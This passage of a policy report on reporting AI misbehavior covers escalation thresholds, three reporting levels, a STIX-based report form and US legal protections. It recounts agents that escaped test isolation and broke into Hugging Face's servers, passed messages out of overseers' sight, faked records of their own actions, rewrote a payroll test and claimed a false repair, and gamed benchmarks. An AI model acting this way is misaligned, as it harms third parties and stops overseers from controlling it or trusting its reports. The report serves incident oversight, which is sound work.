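The procedure worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code. It had more difficulty with harm that builds up. Thousands of people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of others without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. A single image would not have been severe enough to escalate, so the case escalated only because the procedure grouped related incidents. Even then, the grouped incidents did not reach the required level in any one category of harm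 by the scale's numerical descriptions, so the result depended partly on the assessors' judgment.

The paper identifies four reasons why current rules, including the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, detect too little:

- They usually wait for confirmed harm, even when the developer can see the danger but not the harm.
- They assess incidents one at a time and miss the total.
- They use legal terms, such as "serious harm to a person's health", that a developer cannot test against its data.
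- They look for separate events, although some harms are continuous and have no clear beginning or end.

For the last problem, Gomez and colleagues recommend a method from finance. Banks always lose some money to fraud, so they set a tolerance and escalate when losses exceed it. The same approach suits routine misbehavior by agents, if companies first agree on what to count.

Two of the ten cases are especially relevant to misbehavior. In one, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The procedure issued an alert even though nobody had identified the agent's operator or model. In the other, Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, and the procedure discarded the case because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. A warning scheme with the same initial requirement would probably have discarded the RubyGems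 incident in May, when the packages looked like the work of human attackers. It would be better to let reporters mark the AI system's role as unknown.

The study is good evidence of how such rules can fail, but not of how often they do, because it covers only ten incidents, which the researchers chose and scored themselves. They acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different results.

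### Which near misses to include

Near misses could easily outnumber all other incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Few governments have much experience collecting reports of AI near misses. According to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

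A scheme could limit how many near misses it accepts by adopting the eighth criterion from Gomez and colleagues, which admits only those that reveal a type of failure that could affect other systems. They applied it to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm resulted, but a criminal could have done a great deal of harm, and the procedure led to an alert.

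The takeover of OpenAI's package service in late June would also qualify, because other developers give their agents similar services. If a coding agent alters a test and the usual code review catches it, the event only needs to be counted.

### A million runs a day

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that a developer's agents carry out a million runs a day, where a run is one attempt at a task from start to finish. How many reports would the developer have to send if every case of cheating were reportable?

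The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, provides rates to try when setting thresholds. Its test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks and covers 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

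The number of cases is the number of runs multiplied by the rate. The last column assumes that an analyst needs ten minutes per case and works eight hours a day.

| Model | Rate in Gray Swan's test | Cases per day in a million runs | Analysts needed each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8,000 | 167 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80,000 | 1,667 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 186,000 | 3,875 |
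| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 628,000 | 13,083 |

American aviation's voluntary reporting system, often considered the best of its kind, has received about 2 million reports since 1975. The developer would match that total in 250 days at the lowest rate and in just over three days at the highest.

These rates do not transfer to real use. Gray Swan chose the scenarios, and customers' tasks may offer fewer opportunities to cheat, or different ones. The software and instructions around a model also greatly affect how often it misbehaves. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in its hacking tests could drop more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that a strict warning reduced cheating on a hacking benchmark from 33.0% to 8.5%. Without such a warning, 37.1% of successful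 runs involved cheating, whereas earlier audits of the benchmark Cybench had found it in 3.4% of successful runs and 0.3% of all logs.

Still, the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rate. If real agents cheated one-hundredth as often as the best model in the test, this one developer would have 80 cases a day, or about 29,000 a year. The entire AI Incident Database has roughly 1,700 incidents.

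Reporting only severe cases would reduce the volume, but perhaps not enough. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 unverified reports of misbehavior that users posted online. An automated classifier rated 3.4% of them severe and 17.1% significant. At that rate, 8,000 cases a day would include 272 severe ones. The true share is probably lower because people are more likely to post about serious problems, but someone would still have to find the severe cases among the 8,000.

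The developer should still count low-stakes cases and send in a sample. Models that cheat when little is at stake may also cheat when the stakes are higher, as the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, suggests.

### Notices, reports and counts

The scheme below has three levels, each using the triggers that work best for it. Harm can move an event to a higher level, but no level requires it.

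| Level | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The system may have got past an access control on an outside organization's computers; nobody has contained it; or serious harm has happened or is close | 24 hours |
| Report | A safeguard failed in a way the developer had not planned for; the system deceived monitors; a near miss could recur elsewhere; several customers have the same fault; a rate exceeds its tolerance; or a notice needs a fuller account | 7 days |
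| Count | Any other event that fits one of the scheme's conduct labels | Every three months, with a random sample |

The deadline for a notice or report should run from when an employee, customer or monitoring tool raises a suspicion that nobody has ruled out, even if senior managers do not yet understand the event. OpenAI's leaders still did not understand the message board more than a month after an internal team first saw it.

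A 24-hour deadline matches the shortest in the state laws, but a notice needs only a few lines. OpenAI now expects its own staff to act much faster, pausing the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm.

The events of the summer support a seven-day deadline for the second level. OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged the agents' network activity on June 27, so a report would have been due on July 4, four days before agents reached the internet again. With a 15-day deadline, it would have been due on July 12, when they were already inside Hugging Face. Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the intrusion, but it would at least have required someone at OpenAI to write down that agents were using the package service to communicate.

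For the counts, a random sample is enough to measure common behavior. If 0.8% of runs involve cheating, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 80 cases. The standard error is the square root of 0.008 × 0.992 / 10,000, or about 0.09 percentage points, so the developer's estimate will usually fall between 0.6% and 1.0%. If the rate doubled, the change would be obvious. Two analysts could read the 80 cases in a day if an automated monitor found them, though they should also read some runs the monitor didn't flag.

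Sampling is an unreliable way to detect rare events. At the rate in the Claude case, one in 23,500, a random sample of 10,000 runs would have a 65% chance of containing no intrusions. Developers therefore need automated checks on every run that alert them to the kinds of conduct that require a notice or a report.

### The test cases at each level

| Case | First sign | Level and deadline | What happened |
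|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' message board | Internal team sees it around May 26 | Report, about June 2 | No known outside report |
| The same agents, a month later | Network alert on June 27 | Report, July 4 | No known outside report; test continued |
| Takeover of the package service | OpenAI's responders find it on July 5 | Report, July 12 | OpenAI told JFrog about the software flaw on July 6 |
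| Hugging Face intrusion | Alert about agents inside OpenAI's systems on July 19 | Notice, July 20 | OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 |
| Claude in Irregular's tests | Anthropic identifies all three incidents by July 24 | Notice, July 25 | Anthropic sent notices on July 27 |
| Gemini in Irregular's tests | Irregular's warning in late July, at the latest | Notice, one day later | Google has not published the date |
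| Medicare portal | OpenAI documents the incident by August 12 | Notice, August 13 | OpenAI emailed on September 10 |
| RubyGems | RubyGems sees the packages on May 11 and 12 | Notice from RubyGems within a day, AI role unknown | RubyGems reported an attack; OpenAI reportedly sent it no notice |
| German-language wiki | Not public | Report, or a notice if agents got past an access control | Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI told the EU |
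| Gym booking assistant | Not public | Notice | The press reported it |
| Payroll agent (hypothetical) | Complaints about pay | Count for one customer; report once others have the same fault | The developer wants to warn others |

An event can move up a level when new facts emerge. OpenAI later established that on May 26, agents in an unrelated experiment had used login tokens they found online to create a repository on Hugging Face. If anyone had discovered this at the time, OpenAI would have had to give notice about Hugging Face more than six weeks before the intrusion.

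The same rules apply to outside evaluators. In August, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that agents in AISI's tests had taken unauthorized actions, including trying to trick a human into running malicious code. The case called for a notice if that person was outside the test and could still run the code. Otherwise, a report within seven days would have been enough.

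In the gym case, one customer lost a place on a waiting list. The case still requires the same 24-hour notice as an attack on 41 servers, because the assistant got around a rule in another company's booking system. Requiring a minimum amount of damage would exclude this case but might also exclude the Medicare portal incident, so it seems better to accept some trivial notices. Once a fault has been reported, the scheme can move later cases to the counts, as long as the developer still tells each victim.

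### How too many or too few reports would show

Over-reporting is easier to see than under-reporting. The backlog grows, analysts take longer to get to each notice, and a smaller share of notices leads to a warning or a question. If most of the extra notices concern a familiar fault, the scheme can ask for counts of that fault instead of individual notices. If they are ordinary product complaints, the instructions are probably too vague.

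Under-reporting is harder to detect because the evidence is missing. If nearly all reports describe serious harm, members are probably withholding near misses, which far outnumber harmful incidents in other industries. Another sign is a rush of reports about old incidents after one company makes a disclosure, as happened in the summer of 2026. Low participation is a third sign. Only 23 of about 800 American railroads had joined a confidential reporting program modeled on the one for aviation, according to a 2022 GAO report.

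A scheme can also estimate how many incidents it misses by comparing independent sources. Suppose that developers report 60 incidents in a year, outside researchers find 40, and 30 are on both lists. Developers reported three quarters of the incidents that the researchers found. If they also reported three quarters of all incidents, the total is about 80. The true total is probably higher, because conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both lists. Aviation provides an example of good coverage, where one study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the authorities' reporting systems.

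Outside tests are a rougher check. If a model cheats in 18.6% of Gray Swan's runs and its developer reports no cases from millions of its own runs, the model may behave better in actual use. The scheme's operators should still ask how many of those millions of runs the developer monitored, and with what tools.

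## Designing the report form

A company reporting an incident has to describe it so that people who were not there can use the report. STIX, the machine-readable language that threat-sharing bodies already use, can record who was affected, what traces the system left on computers and how certain the reporter is, but it has no fields for the model's version, instructions or permissions. Adding those fields to STIX is probably better than creating a separate format, because ISACs could then store and forward the reports with little change to their software.

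### What STIX can already describe

A STIX record consists of objects, each describing one thing, and the links between them. The threat actor object is the worst fit for a misbehaving AI system. OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) defines threat actors as people or groups "believed to be operating with malicious intent", with optional fields for their motivation, sophistication and resources. An analyst might still enter the payroll agent here because it did the damage. If the analyst linked it to its developer with the standard label "attributed-to", the record would mean that the developer was the attacker's real identity.

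The tool object is misleading in another way. It covers legitimate software that threat actors use in their attacks, so it describes misuse.

The attack pattern object describes how adversaries try to compromise their targets. Like MITRE ATLAS, it can therefore describe an intrusion by agents but not a rewritten test.

An indicator must contain a pattern that software can search for, which suits the victim's part of a report. Elastic, which sells detection software, found that its existing rules covered the types of behavior in the Hugging Face intrusion, such as collecting credentials and moving from one group of servers to another. Indicators can also help two companies discover that they are investigating the same event, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did on July 20. A misbehavior report should therefore include indicators even when blocking them would be pointless.

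Three other objects fit well:

- **Identity** describes people, organizations and systems. It has a free field for roles, which a scheme could fill with "developer", "deployer" or "affected third party".
- **Observed data** holds raw facts, such as a file or a network connection, without any claim about what they mean. It can record the altered payroll test without calling it an attack.
- **Opinion** lets one organization state how far it agrees with another's record, and why. OpenAI could have used it to answer the researchers who attributed the RubyGems attack to its agents.

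The incident object, which should connect all this information, has only a name and a description besides general fields such as dates and labels. OASIS calls it a "stub" and suggests that users extend it.

OASIS's draft *Incident Extension Suite* (2024) suits AI misbehavior better than the standard it extends. It adds objects for events, their impacts and responders' tasks. An event need not be the work of an attacker, and the draft gives a system administrator's mistake as an example. An incident stays "suspected" until there is enough information for a firmer finding. Reporters can note how precise a date is. One category of impact covers damage to an organization's ability to audit what happened, which would apply when agents falsify logs. But the draft's event types come from cybersecurity, and the draft has no fields for the AI system itself.

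### Adding an AI system to STIX

Anyone can publish a STIX extension, which can define a new kind of object, add a labeled block of fields inside an existing object, or add fields to that object's top level. The last method is risky because two organizations may choose the same field name for different things. An extension cannot redefine a standard object, so nobody can adapt the threat actor object by removing malicious intent from its definition.

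A misbehavior scheme needs a new object for the AI system and extra fields inside the incident object. With a separate object for the system, the payroll developer could describe its agent once and link every affected customer's incident to it. Stretching an existing object would save work at first, but it can confuse users. The bloggers at dogesec, who write for people who work with threat data, considered using the vulnerability object for general types of software weakness. This confused many users, who expected to find only specific, numbered vulnerabilities there, so the bloggers defined a new object.

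Designers can publish a STIX extension without waiting for OASIS, the standards body. Mavroeidis and Zych (2022), in *Cybersecurity Playbook Sharing with STIX 2.1*, published one that lets organizations attach machine-readable response plans to STIX records. OASIS has a procedure for adding extensions to the standard later.

At least one published schema adds AI models to STIX, but those models are security products that detect attacks. *A STIX Schema Design for Interoperable Feature Sharing Among AI Security Models* (K. Taehun and K. Hwankuk, 2025) proposes adding a model's identifier, name and score to an indicator. People designing a report form for AI misbehavior could borrow the idea of a model identifier, but would have to design the other fields themselves.

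The main weakness of extensions is that recipients' software may not support them, and may then ignore the extension or reject the whole record. The most important facts should therefore also appear in the incident's ordinary text description, and the scheme should test its records with members' software before relying on them.

### Recording possible causes

For incidents involving agents, Ezell and colleagues provide a detailed list of causes to choose from. They borrow from the study of human error in fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes that runs from an organization's habits to one person's mistake. Their framework has three parts:

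- **System factors** stay the same wherever the agent is used. They include its training data and feedback, the learning method, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its users and tools).
- **Contextual factors** vary with the job. They include the definition of the task, the available tools and the information the agent receives.
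- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures to observe, understand, decide or act. The term does not imply that the agent thinks as a person does.

In the payroll case, training may have rewarded the agent whenever a test passed, which would be a system factor. The customer let it edit the test it was supposed to pass, which is a contextual factor. The agent then changed the test instead of the program, which is a decision-making failure. The developer can change the training, and the customer can lock the test files without waiting for the developer.

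The framework works better for confused agents than for competent ones that misbehave. OpenAI's agents observed, understood and acted quite skillfully. The problem was the goal they chose. Ezell and colleagues' decision-making category covers this, but it also covers an agent that forgets what it was doing. The factors are therefore more useful as suspected causes than as the main classification, which should still be based on what the agent did.

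A first report should not require any of them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Even with full access to the model, the company could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to cause this.

Ezell and colleagues say a report should include redacted logs and identify the exact model and system version, the tools and their versions, and settings that would help someone repeat the event. They say the developer should keep for investigators the complete logs, a history of changes to the system, and details of how the agent got access to each tool.

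The report should also include how the agent got access, because someone may need to change a password as a result. Ezell and colleagues' examples include credentials from the user or developer and accounts the agent created itself. After the summer of 2026, the form also needs an option for credentials the agent found or guessed.

### What other forms ask for

In 2025 the OECD published a common framework of 29 criteria for reporting AI incidents. Sidhu and colleagues compare it with the European Commission's form and with proposals from CSET. The OECD's framework emphasizes the circumstances of use more than the others do, including how autonomous the system was and whether several systems interacted. Both details are essential in a report on an event like the one at Hugging Face.

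It also covers a wide range of affected groups, such as children, businesses and trade unions, while the Commission's form concentrates on users. A form limited to users would leave out most victims of the summer's intrusions, because the companies whose systems the agents entered were not using those agents.

The OECD's questions about causes are less suitable for a first report. The reporter has to say whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can choose from specific explanations such as human error, intentional misuse and overreliance. CSET also favors detailed categories from the start. The Commission requires only a likely cause at first and the definitive one in the final report. The Commission's approach is more realistic, given how long it took to explain the Hugging Face intrusion.

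Sidhu and colleagues published their own template in July 2026, with several features worth copying. Each report is marked as initial, follow-up or final, and the receiving body gives the initial report a number that links it to later ones. The reporter marks dates and quantities as known, estimated or unknown. The reporter is also told to describe observable behavior and avoid explaining its causes.

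The template would still have caused difficulties in 2026. It focuses mainly on systems already in use, so its list of intended uses includes facial recognition and medical diagnosis but neither coding nor security testing. It requires the model's name and version, which a victim often cannot know. It has an optional field for safeguards but none for how people noticed the event, whether it happened again, or how anyone checked the records. It defines the "end date" as the date the system returned to normal. After Hugging Face had shut the agents out of its servers, other agents were still attacking OpenAI's own systems, so the form needs separate dates for the end of the harm and the end of the behavior.

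### The fields of a misbehavior report

The form below is based on these sources and on what the recent incidents required. The details in the last column are invented to show how the payroll developer might complete the form.

| Field | What the reporter enters | Payroll example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Developer, model, version, scaffolding and settings | Coding agent, version 4.2, default settings |
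| Safeguards | Which were on, which were off or weakened, and why | All on; none protected test files |
| Instructions and incentives | The task, any standing instructions, and how the work was scored | Repair the overtime program; success meant passing the test |
| Permissions and tools | What the system was allowed to use, what it used, and how it got access | Customer allowed it to edit all project files |
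| Conduct | What it did, in order | Changed the test so that any result passed |
| Statements | What it said about its work, next to what the record shows | Reported the repair complete; program unchanged |
| Discovery | Who noticed, how and when; any earlier signs | Employees complained weeks later |
| Stopping | Who ended the harm and the behavior, how and when | Wages corrected; agent suspended at this customer only |
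| Recurrence | Related cases, and the results of any attempts to repeat the event | Other customers affected; 6 of 20 attempts |
| Affected parties | Who was affected, how, and whether anyone has told them | Employees and customer told; other customers not yet |
| Traces | Addresses, accounts, file fingerprints and other details that could match another report | Fingerprint of the altered test |
| Records | Which records exist, who could have changed them, and how someone checked them | Transcript matches the customer's file history |

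Each entry carries the same marks as the conduct labels ("known", "suspected" or "unknown"), plus "estimated" for dates and numbers and "withheld" for what the reporter will not share. A blank field could mean either "unknown" or "withheld". OASIS's draft deals with a similar problem by treating a missing victim count as information the reporter is not sharing, so a reporter who means there were no victims has to enter zero.

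The incentives field is easy to neglect because the instructions may look harmless, but without it OpenAI could have left the scorer out of its report. The form also needs separate fields for the agent's statements and its conduct so that readers can compare them.

The discovery field would show which kinds of monitoring work. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI services in the cloud in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. For example, if most reports of false accounts come from customer complaints, developers' monitors are probably missing them.

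The entry for recurrence has to include the number of attempts, because agents do not behave the same way every time. If an agent alters tests in 10% of runs, the chance that 20 repeat runs will all be clean is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12%. "Could not reproduce" therefore means little without the number of attempts. In Muncaster (2026), *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, the security executive Jacob Krell says that failures of this kind often have "no signature to match and no fix to deploy". Other companies therefore need to know the circumstances in which the behavior appears so that they can test for it.

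Nobody can complete all twelve fields in a day. For a 24-hour notice, the reporter need only describe the conduct, say who noticed it and when, name anyone who may be affected, state whether it is still going on, and give a contact. The reporter should add traces if there are any and mark the remaining fields "unknown".

### Whether the records can be trusted

A transcript may be incomplete because the developer did not store everything, or wrong because the agent altered it, as some of OpenAI's agents did. The records field should state whether the agent could write to the log, whether the log has gaps, and whether anyone compared it with a record the agent could not reach, such as the victim's server logs.

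The model's recorded reasoning needs the same caution. Ezell and colleagues warn that it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, so the form should quote it as evidence of motive rather than record the motive as established.

A file's fingerprint is a short code computed from its contents, and it changes if anyone edits the file. STIX can already record fingerprints, so a developer could send a transcript's fingerprint with the first notice and keep the transcript itself. An investigator who received the transcript months later could then check that nobody had changed it since the fingerprint was computed. The fingerprint would not reveal changes the agent made before then.

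None of this helps if the developer has deleted the transcript. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's policy as of 2025 was to keep business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation. OpenAI took about 55 days to discover the Medicare portal incident. If a developer with a 30-day limit took that long to discover an incident at a customer, it would no longer have the transcript unless it had already had a reason to keep it. Some customers also have agreements that the developer will store nothing. The form should therefore record when the evidence is due for deletion and whether the developer has suspended the deletion.

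### What to leave out

A full transcript may contain a customer's documents, a developer's trade secrets and working instructions for an attack. But a report that leaves out too much can leave the cause of an incident unclear. In 2025 researchers found a vulnerability, which they called EchoLeak, that let a malicious email make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed it, but the public notices omitted how or why the assistant had followed the email's instructions. Ezell and colleagues could list only possible causes, and concluded that investigators would need the logs and the history of changes to judge whether the fix was adequate.

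The safest way to handle personal data is to send only the lines that show the conduct and to replace names with neutral labels. The payroll report, for example, can quote the altered test and the agent's message without including any employee's wages. Even this approach is imperfect, since Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from anonymized data.

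Trade secrets are a more difficult problem because the developer decides what counts as one. A developer may reasonably refuse to circulate its whole system prompt. It can instead summarize the relevant instruction, such as "finish tasks without asking questions". But a summary can make a bad instruction look better, so the developer should keep the exact wording for investigators, send its fingerprint with the report, and mark the field "withheld", with a reason. An unreleased model can have a code name if the developer uses the same one in every report.

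The form needs a different rule for harmful methods, because general readers often don't need the details. If an agent has exploited an unpatched flaw, the company that can fix the flaw needs the exact steps immediately. Other recipients usually need to know only the type of flaw and how to check whether they are exposed. The same applies to a prompt that reliably makes a model ignore its restrictions.

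STIX can support this because it allows a separate sharing label for each field. A report's title could be GREEN, its description AMBER and its technical details RED. But the standard includes only the four older Traffic Light Protocol labels, so AMBER+STRICT would need an extension.

Even authorized recipients may have trouble analyzing the evidence. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), Hugging Face first tried to analyze the intrusion with leading AI models, but their safeguards blocked work related to malicious software. It then turned to GLM, a Chinese model. A body that plans to sort reports with AI should make sure in advance that its models will process them.

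### The Hugging Face report at three dates

The table below shows how the form could have looked if Hugging Face had filed the first version and OpenAI had added its own information once it knew that its agents were responsible. The three versions are dated July 16 (when Hugging Face announced the intrusion), July 27 and August 26.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) began by stating that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion "end to end". The company had found unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials, and was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data. It did not know which model was used. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* notes that the company also could not say whether the attackers had used a commercial service or a model on their own computers. The case looked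 like misuse, but an honest first report would have left open whether a person was in charge.

By July 27, OpenAI had accepted responsibility, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) could state that no human had directed the attack. The final version adds the findings from OpenAI's technical report and from Wijk and colleagues.

| Field | First notice, July 16 | Update, July 27 | Final report, August 26 |
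|---|---|---|---|
| System | AI agents (known); model and developer unknown | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI prototype (known) | About 1,200 agents, of which about 700 joined the attack (estimated) |
| Outside direction | Unknown | None (known) | None (known) |
| Safeguards | Unknown | Some switched off for a test (known) | Isolation from the internet and between agents also failed (known) |
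| Instructions and incentives | Unknown | Hacking test (known); wish to pass it (suspected) | Many tasks impossible; agents wanted to fool the scorer (known) |
| Permissions and tools | No permission to enter Hugging Face's systems (known); other permissions unknown | Internet access unauthorized; stolen credentials used (known) | Entry to the internet through the package service (known) |
| Conduct | Access to internal datasets and credentials (known) | Commands run on production servers (known) | 41 servers entered; four private code repositories downloaded (known) |
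| Statements | Unknown | Unknown | Some agents falsified records of their own actions (known) |
| Discovery | By Hugging Face that week, partly with AI (known) | OpenAI made the connection on July 20 (known) | Earlier signs at OpenAI from late May (known) |
| Stopping | Hugging Face had responded (known); end of the agents' activity unknown | Hugging Face had contained the intrusion (known) | Main intrusion July 11 to 13 (known); OpenAI to give the date when the behavior ended |
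| Recurrence | Unknown | Other agents attacked OpenAI's own systems (known) | Agents rebuilt their message board after OpenAI's repairs in July (known) |
| Affected parties | Hugging Face (known); partners and customers unknown | Other companies' services also used (known) | JFrog, Modal's customer and a storage company added (known) |
| Traces | Addresses and accounts from server logs (withheld from the public) | Credentials, storage account and server name match OpenAI's records (known) | Linked to reports from the other companies |
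| Records | Hugging Face's logs; agents' transcripts unavailable | Both companies' records match on key points (known) | Outside investigators read transcripts (known); events of May rest on OpenAI's account |

The first version has many unknowns but would still have been worth sending. If Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's server in its evidence by July 16 and entered it under "traces", the body receiving the report could have asked OpenAI about the server that day.

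Later versions of a report should not overwrite earlier ones. The report of July 16 would show that a capable victim, looking at its own servers, could not tell a runaway test from a criminal attack. Someone who read only the final version would miss this and might design the next form assuming that victims can tell the difference.

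## Protecting organizations that report their own systems

A full report on the Hugging Face intrusion would help other developers, but it would also help anyone who wanted to sue OpenAI. It would list the safeguards the company had switched off, the impossible tasks it had set, and the warning signs its staff had seen since May. A cautious lawyer would probably advise sending no more than the law requires. American law protects some warnings of this kind, but it mainly covers the technical details of an intrusion. It does little to protect a developer from a suit over what its system did, and the main statute expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it.

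### Why a developer risks more than a victim

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, its main legal risk was that customers or regulators would accuse it of protecting customer data poorly. It could respond that someone else had broken in, a defense that isn't available to a developer reporting its own agent.

In American courts, a plaintiff can generally use a company's own statements as evidence against it. The federal rules of evidence make an exception for repairs, so a plaintiff could not prove negligence by showing that OpenAI later fixed its package service. Many courts do not extend that exception to a report explaining what went wrong. A developer can therefore take less legal risk by repairing a fault quietly than by explaining it to others.

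The most useful parts of a misbehavior report are also the most damaging to the company that files it. To win a negligence suit, a plaintiff normally has to show that the company should have foreseen the harm and took too little care to prevent it. A report that describes earlier warning signs and disabled safeguards supplies much of that proof.

Companies sometimes try to keep an investigation confidential by having their lawyers commission it in preparation for a lawsuit, but this is unreliable. After a hacker stole customer data from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm commissioned a report from the security company Mandiant. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the plaintiffs suing it, in part because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. A developer that writes an analysis to warn other companies would have an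 even weaker claim that it was preparing for a lawsuit.

### Computer-crime law and civil suits

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. Fischer and Presta argue that when AI systems act on their own, nobody is clearly responsible under this law. Prosecutors cannot charge an AI agent, and no public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google wanted a real company's servers entered. Australia's equivalent offense, which would matter for the Medicare portal, also requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorized.

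The defense gets weaker once a developer knows what its agents are doing. If OpenAI's engineers had seen agents running commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11 and let the test continue, a prosecutor could argue that they intended the access that followed. The warnings in May and June mostly concerned OpenAI's own package service, so they don't show that kind of knowledge. A report fixes a date by which the company knew, which gives its lawyers a reason to delay it. But the company can protect itself better by stopping the agents.

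Victims can also sue under the hacking law if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. Investigating an intrusion would easily cost more than that. But they would still have to show intent, and the law expressly rules out suits over the negligent design of software.

What remains is mostly state law on negligence, defective products and contracts. Fischer and Presta write that companies mostly "bear no responsibility" when their agents break out and hack. That may be right about crime, but it is too strong for civil law, where a plaintiff alleging negligence need not show that anyone wanted the intrusion. Such a suit would have other difficulties:

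- **Hugging Face** would have to show that OpenAI owed a duty of care to a company outside the test. Many states restrict negligence suits between strangers over purely financial losses, such as the cost of an investigation. OpenAI could also point to the weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems.
- **The organizations that Claude entered** could blame Anthropic, its evaluator Irregular, or both. The two firms' misunderstanding about internet access would then become the center of the case, and each would have a reason to say little about it.
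- **The payroll company** has a contract with the developer of its coding agent, which probably limits what it can recover. Its employees signed no such contract but lost less money.

The developer may therefore fear lawsuits more than its actual legal risk warrants. That fear still affects reporting, because a company has to decide what to disclose long before a court decides whether it was liable.

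### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the main American law for companies that exchange security warnings. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2016) reproduces its text. The Act allows a company to share a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure" with other companies or the federal government for a "cybersecurity purpose", meaning to protect computer systems or the information on them. Before sharing, the company must remove personal information it knows is irrelevant to the threat.

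The legal meaning of "indicator" is much broader than the technical one. It covers malicious addresses, but also information necessary to describe a vulnerability, a way of defeating a security control, the harm an incident caused, or any other threat attribute that no law forbids disclosing. A written account of an agent's behavior can therefore qualify.

If the information qualifies, the Act offers four main protections.

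**Liability.** The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to dismiss any suit against a private company "for the sharing or receipt" of an indicator. A company that shares information with the federal government generally has to use the channel run by the Department of Homeland Security. The provision creates no duty to share a warning or to act on one.

Competitors do not violate antitrust law by exchanging threat indicators or by helping one another prevent or investigate a threat. This exemption doesn't cover price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or competitive plans.

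Journalists and competitors cannot use freedom-of-information requests to obtain the shared information from the government. Sharing it with the federal government also doesn't waive trade-secret protection or any existing legal privilege.

Federal and state agencies may not use the information to regulate a company's "lawful activities", including through enforcement actions. They may use it to inform new cybersecurity rules.

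### Testing a report about one's own model

A misbehaving agent's actions can count as a "cybersecurity threat" under the Act, which defines the term as an action on or through an information system that may result in an "unauthorized effort to adversely impact" the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information. The definition doesn't require the actor to be an outsider, a criminal or even a human. OpenAI's agents took credentials and private code from servers that Hugging Face had not authorized them to use, which easily meets the definition. It does not seem to matter that the company reporting the incident also built the agents.

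The agent's motive need not disqualify a report of malicious reconnaissance or malicious cyber command and control. Despite the word "malicious" in both names, neither of the Act's definitions requires that the intruder meant harm. The Act defines malicious reconnaissance as probing or monitoring a system to find its vulnerabilities, if the method is associated with a known or suspected threat. The definition on GovInfo gives "anomalous patterns of communications" as an example. Malicious cyber command and control means a method of unauthorized remote access or use.

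The word "necessary" is a bigger problem. An indicator is information necessary to describe or identify something on the Act's list. The flaw in the package service clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether the impossible tasks and the agents' plan to fool the scorer do. OpenAI could argue that they are attributes of the threat, since another developer needs them to recognize the same danger in its own tests. A plaintiff could reply that anyone can close the flaw without knowing why the agents used it. The argument for protection seems reasonable, but a careful lawyer would not rely on it and would be most likely to delete the part of the report that distinguishes misbehavior from an ordinary attack.

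The 2015 Act offers weaker protection for reports of deception without an intrusion. The payroll agent had permission to edit every file in the project. The developer might argue that rewriting the test was an unauthorized effort to harm the integrity of information, because nobody had approved it. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person does not exceed authorized access under the hacking law by misusing information that they were entitled to obtain. That ruling doesn't control the meaning of the 2015 Act, but it would encourage a court to treat the agent's edits as authorized. The agent's false claim that it had finished the repair did not affect the security of any system, so a report about the claim alone would almost certainly fall outside the Act.

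Unlike deceiving a customer, falsifying a security log harms the log's integrity and may also defeat a security control, and the Act lists both. A model that deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous skills doesn't alter a log or defeat such a control.

| Case | Is there a "cybersecurity threat"? | Details most likely to qualify | Details that may not |
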